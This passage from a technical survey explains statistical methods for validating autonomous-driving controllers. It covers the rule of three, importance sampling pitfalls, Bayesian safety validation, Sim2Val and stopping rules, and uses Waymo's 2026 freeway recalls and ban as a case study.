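The number of runs is a large part of that cost. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a controller that fails in 10% of runs from one that fails in 20%, a tester needs about 200 runs of each. At the Fremont team's pace of 25 runs a day, testing both in a single scenario would take eight people 16 days. Conditions also have to stay the same throughout, but traffic and light change constantly on an open road. Even on the closed track, the closest distance in case M2 ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

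Research controllers are also hard to install in a car. Each needs cameras in the same positions as in its training data, a computer that can run it fast enough, and a safe way for a human to take over. Some researchers use small vehicles instead, as in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025). This tests the controller with real cameras and real physics, but a small vehicle's viewpoint and handling differ from a car's.

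Companies that already test on roads can instead simulate drives their cars have already made. *Sim2Val* (2025) took junctions, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end controller, replayed two seconds of each recording, then let the controller drive in simulation for eight more. Measures such as how well the car stayed in the centre of its lane correlated closely with those from the real drives, and *Sim2Val* uses such correlations to reduce the amount of road testing. However, these were mostly everyday manoeuvres, and a simulator that reproduces lane-keeping well may not reproduce the rare mistakes that lead to crashes.

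## Estimating how often the controller fails and when to stop testing

A list of failures found by a search does not give the failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$, because the search picked scenes where the controller was likely to fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Their search produced 571 failures in 999 runs, about 100 times the rate they estimate for the situations the network would meet, which is about 0.58%.

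A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the controller may be good or the search may have looked in the wrong places. Elimelech and colleagues' best planner needed 110 tests on average to find a crash on the hard track. If the number of tests it needs varies as much as it would with random sampling, about 37% of its searches would find nothing in their first 110 tests, even though the controller fails in one scene in 240.

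### What a clean record is worth

Random sampling does allow a conclusion. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent scenes from the distribution $p(s)$ that the car will meet, and the controller passes them all. If its failure probability is $P$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-P)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $P$ at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-P) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

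For small $P$, $\ln(1-P)$ is almost exactly $-P$, so

$$P \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a controller drives n independently sampled scenes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate per scene is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 scenes without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million such scenes. At 20 seconds each, that is about 1.9 years of simulated driving, which a hundred simulators running at real-time speed would finish in about a week.

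A controller that fails once in a million scenes would fail more often than human drivers crash. At 30 mph, a 20-second scene covers a sixth of a mile, so the controller would fail about once every 167,000 miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. Showing that a controller crashes no more often than that would take about 4.4 million scenes without a failure.

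The rule also requires independent scenes and an unchanged controller. A hundred scenes cut from one drive on a wet street provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, and the count must restart from zero after the controller is retrained.

Estimating the failure probability $P$ takes more runs than bounding it. For a relative standard error of $\varepsilon$, plain sampling needs about $1/(P\varepsilon^2)$ runs. If $P$ is one in a million and the tester wants a 10% error, that comes to 100 million scenes, or 63 years of simulated driving.

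### Drawing dangerous scenes more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing scenes from another distribution $q(s)$, called the proposal, in which dangerous scenes are more common. A weight on each failure corrects for this:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, \mathbb{1}\{R(s_i) \notin \psi\}.$$

If the proposal draws a scene 500 times as often as it occurs in reality, a failure in that scene counts as 1/500 of a failure.

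Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a close cut-in, and the controller fails in 2% of those and in no other scenes, so its failure probability is 0.00002. A plain sample of 10,000 scenes would contain about ten cut-ins and probably no failures. If the proposal puts a cut-in in half the scenes, the same 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00002, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need five million runs for the same accuracy.

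A poor proposal can hide failures. Suppose the controller also fails in 5% of scenes with low sun straight ahead, and these make up another one scene in 1,000. The true failure probability is then 0.00007. The tester doesn't know about this and uses a proposal that draws such scenes only once in 100,000. In 199 out of 200 experiments of 10,000 runs, the tester sees no sun failures, and the estimate stays near 0.00002 with an apparent error of 10%. In the remaining experiment, a single failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.01. The average over many experiments is correct, but almost every tester would get an estimate 3.5 times too low, with no sign that anything is wrong.

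If the proposal never draws a scene in which the controller can fail, the estimated failure probability is too low even on average. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) give an example in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, using a balancing pendulum that can fall to either side. They learned a proposal with the cross-entropy method, and it ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction. The resulting estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about 5 percentage points over ten trials, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the mistake.

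As a partial safeguard, the tester can draw a tenth of the scenes from $p(s)$. No weight can then exceed 10, so one strange run has less influence on the result. But in the example, this tenth is only 1,000 scenes, and about one of them would have low sun. The controller would probably pass it.

### Rare-event simulation of driving systems

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) extended importance sampling from simplified lane-change models to complete driving systems with simulated sensors. They recreated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California in simulation and placed the ego vehicle among five other cars driven by networks trained on recorded highway traffic. Each scenario specified every car's starting position, heading and speed, plus 404 network weights that affected how the other cars drove.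 A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, which was 0.14 seconds in the strictest test.

O'Kelly and colleagues learned the proposal with the cross-entropy method. Under this proposal, the other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster. They report that it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

The saving in total runs is smaller, because learning a proposal takes runs too. For a lidar-driven controller, the researchers used 500,000 runs to learn the proposal and 100,000 to make the estimate. At the strictest threshold, the standard error was 8.9 in a million, whereas plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had an error of about 4.6 in a million. For a camera-driven controller, they kept the same settings but used 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the estimate. The error fell from 4.6 to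 1.8 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need four to five times as many runs to match that, even counting the runs used for learning.

The estimates for the camera-driven controller were below those from plain sampling at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the estimate was 19 ± 3 in 100,000, compared with 43 ± 9 from plain sampling. Chance may explain part of the difference, but a proposal that missed some of the failures would also lower the estimates.

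#### Modelling where the failures are

Moss and colleagues' method, Bayesian safety validation, suits scenes with very few variables. Their runway test had two, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The method fits a Gaussian process, as in Bayesian optimisation, but the model learns from simple passes and failures and predicts the probability of failure. Each round adds three runs:

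1. One where the model is most uncertain, with some preference for likely scenes.
2. One near the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
3. One drawn from the predicted failure region, with likelier scenes drawn more often.

At the end, the model classifies each scene in a 500-by-500 grid as a pass or a failure. The estimated failure probability is the total probability of the scenes it classifies as failures.

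The runway estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs and needed about 17,000 runs to reach a standard error of 10%. The method was also accurate within 1,000 runs on three artificial problems with known answers.

The result is a model's prediction, though, so a failure region that none of the runs reached can count as safe. The grid is also impractical for larger problems, since six variables at the same resolution would need about 16 quadrillion points. The runway test used single images, so it was not closed-loop.

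#### Choosing disturbances as the run unfolds

Importance sampling is difficult for long runs because every step multiplies the run's weight by another ratio. If each ratio is either 0.8 or 1.25, the weight after 100 steps can range from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁹, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

Delecki and colleagues trained a network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance based on the current state, much as the agent in adaptive stress testing picks each disturbance. The proposal can then apply its strongest disturbances when they matter most. In a test of an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up.

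They gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average size of the error as a share of the true failure probability.

| System | True failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 in 100,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 in 100,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 in 100,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
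| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 in 100,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it from 28% to 9% is equivalent to doing about ten times as many runs. The method reuses its learning runs in the final estimate, so learning requires no extra runs, unlike on Interstate 80. But none of the four systems drove from camera images or lidar scans. The car at the crossing followed a simple formula based on the pedestrian's measured position and speed.

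### Using simulation to sharpen road results

These methods estimate how often a system fails in simulation. *Sim2Val* instead estimates average performance on the road, using a few road tests and many simulated ones. The tester simulates every scene from the road tests and also a larger set of other scenes. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{F} - \beta\,\bar{G} + \beta\,\bar{G}',$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average result on the road, $\bar{G}$ is the simulated average for the same scenes, $\bar{G}'$ is the simulated average for the other scenes, and $\beta$ sets the size of the correction.

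Suppose a car keeps an average of 2.0 metres from other vehicles in 100 road tests. In simulation, it keeps 2.3 metres in the same scenes and 2.5 metres in 1,000 others. The road tests happened to include slightly harder scenes than usual. With $\beta = 0.9$, the corrected estimate is 2.0 − 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.18 metres. If every simulated distance is too large by the same amount, the error cancels out.

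With $n$ road tests, $k$ additional simulations and the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the road and simulated results. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions, $\rho$ was 0.995. With 781 additional simulations, 138 road tests gave the same precision as 807 road tests alone.

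Other correlations were weaker. In an experiment that took place entirely in simulation, *Sim2Val* used cheap open-loop scores to improve estimates of an overall closed-loop driving score. At junctions, the squared correlation was 0.568. Suppose a tester has 1,320 additional open-loop results and wants the precision of 565 closed-loop runs. The number of closed-loop runs needed, $n$, is the solution of

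$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1{,}320}{1{,}320+n} \times 0.568\right) = \frac{1}{565},$$

which is about 305. The method saves 260 closed-loop runs, or 46%. Even with unlimited open-loop results, the tester would need (1 − 0.568) × 565 ≈ 244 closed-loop runs, so this correlation can never save more than 57%.

The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the same distribution and that the true squared correlation is 0.568, which in practice the tester has to estimate. For a walking robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and the basic method saved almost nothing.

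*Sim2Val* estimates averages and leaves rare, severe outcomes for future work. If a controller crashes once in a million scenes, 138 road tests will almost certainly contain no crashes, so there will be no real crashes to correlate with the simulated ones.

### The assumed mix of scenes

Every estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$ depends on the distribution $p(s)$. The cut-in example assumed one close cut-in per 1,000 scenes. If the true rate is one in 250, the controller's failure probability from cut-ins is 0.00008 instead of 0.00002. More simulations would not reveal the mistake, because the standard error measures only random sampling error. Moss and colleagues, who chose their distribution of approach angles by hand, warn that the estimated failure probability depends largely on this choice.

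A tester can report both the failure rate in close cut-ins and the assumed frequency of close cut-ins. That assumption is then easier to check, and anyone with better traffic data can correct the result without running a simulation.

Rare kinds of scene are harder to account for because the rule of three applies to recordings too. If 100,000 recorded scenes contain no loose horses, horses could still appear in up to 3 scenes in 100,000. A controller that hits every horse could then fail 30 times as often as a target of one failure per million scenes allows. To rule this out from recordings alone, the tester would need three million recorded scenes without a horse. Importance sampling lets the tester run fewer simulations but still requires as much data about the world.

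#### What coverage adds

Coverage measures describe how much of the space of possible scenes the tests have reached, and they do not require $p(s)$. The one Moss and colleagues use lays a grid of $m$ points over the space, a distance $\delta$ apart, and finds the distance $d_j$ from each point to the nearest test:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}.$$

If the spacing is 1 and three grid points are 0.2, 0.5 and 3 units from the nearest test, coverage is 1 − (0.2 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.43.

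High coverage does not guarantee a good estimate. In one of Moss and colleagues' artificial problems, an even grid of tests had the highest coverage of five methods, 0.77, and the worst estimate, with an error of 58%. Their own method had the lowest coverage, 0.64, and an error of 0.7%. Coverage counts every part of the space equally, however unlikely its scenes are. It does not reliably indicate a bad estimate either, since the even grid's error in another problem was only 0.3%. Coverage is most useful for finding large gaps in the tests.

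In an open environment, a tester also needs to know how often scenes will contain combinations of objects missing from the description. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, approximates this as the share of recorded scenes whose combination of objects occurs only once in the collection. If 400 of 100,000 recorded scenes have such a combination, about 0.4% of future scenes will contain a combination not in the recordings. A tester could not then claim a failure rate of one in a million without good evidence that the controller handles unfamiliar combinations.

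### Waymo's crash record and freeway ban

A deployed fleet encounters scenes as often as they actually occur, at least on the roads it serves. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. The insurance institute's study found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate.

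Yet in 2026 Waymo also issued recalls over flooded roads and closed construction zones. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company stopped driving on freeways in May after several cars entered closed sections. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software problem could lead them into closed construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). Some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo resumed freeway driving in late July.

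The problem recurred when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. Later that month, it issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

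The crash figure and the ban can both be justified because driving can endanger people without injuring anyone. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries in the Highway 101 incident, so it would not add to a count of injury crashes. But workers may be standing in a closed lane, and a regulator can act before a car hits one. In a simulator, a specification that forbids only collisions would also have passed those drives.

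They also cover different roads. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety data page says its human crash rates are for surface streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. The crash data also end in June, more than four months before the ban.

Even a figure that included every road could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the fleet met a particular kind of scene once every 10 million miles and had an injury crash every time. Over 271 million miles, this would add about 27 crashes to the 185, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still be 79%.

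The failures are not independent either. When one human driver misreads a closure, others may still read it correctly, but robotaxis running the same software can all make the same mistake, as the three cars on Highway 101 seem to have done. A weakness that rarely causes failures across the fleet's total mileage can therefore cause several in one place on the same night.

### Stopping rules

A tester can always run one more scene, so it is best to decide before testing begins when to stop. The test plan should fix the controller version, the specification, the distribution of scenes, the highest acceptable failure probability and the number of runs.

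Restarting the count after a failure makes the test meaningless. Suppose a controller must complete 3,000 scenes in a row without failing to show that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. A controller with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the tester restarts the count after every failure, the controller will eventually pass, after about 19,000 scenes on average.

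Testing many versions causes a similar problem. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The tester can allow for 20 attempts by lowering each version's chance of passing at the limit from 5% to 0.25%, which doubles the number of clean scenes required from $3/P$ to about $6/P$. Every attempt also needs newly drawn scenes, because the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

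Requiring zero failures can reject good controllers. The test plans below all give a 95% upper bound of one failure in a million scenes. The last column gives the chance that a controller with a failure rate of one in five million scenes passes.

| Failures allowed | Scenes needed | Simulated driving | A good controller's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1.9 years | 55% |
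| 1 | 4.7 million | 3.0 years | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 4.0 years | 87% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 6.7 years | 98% |

The tester has to choose the row before testing starts. Moving down a row after a failure gives the controller another chance to pass, which raises the risk of accepting a bad one above 5%.

With importance sampling, a small standard error is not enough reason to stop testing. The tester should also check that no single failure accounts for more than a few per cent of the estimate, and repeat the process with a proposal learned from a different starting point. The tester should compare the failures found in each run as well as the estimates, because two similar estimates can both be wrong. In the pendulum test, a second proposal that pushed only in the other direction could have given a similar estimate that was also about half the true value.

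A falsification search needs a different stopping rule because it does not estimate a probability. The tester can plant known defects, for example by making a copy of the controller ignore orange vehicles, and check whether the search finds them within its budget. If the search finds all of ten randomly chosen defects, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 74% of defects of that kind. If it misses several, finding nothing wrong with the real controller is only weak evidence that the controller has no such defects.

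Finally, rare but dangerous situations need their own limits, because an overall average can hide them. To show that a controller wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 construction closures, a tester must see it handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake. Miles driven on roads without closures do not count towards that number, and neither do closures the car passed before its last software update.
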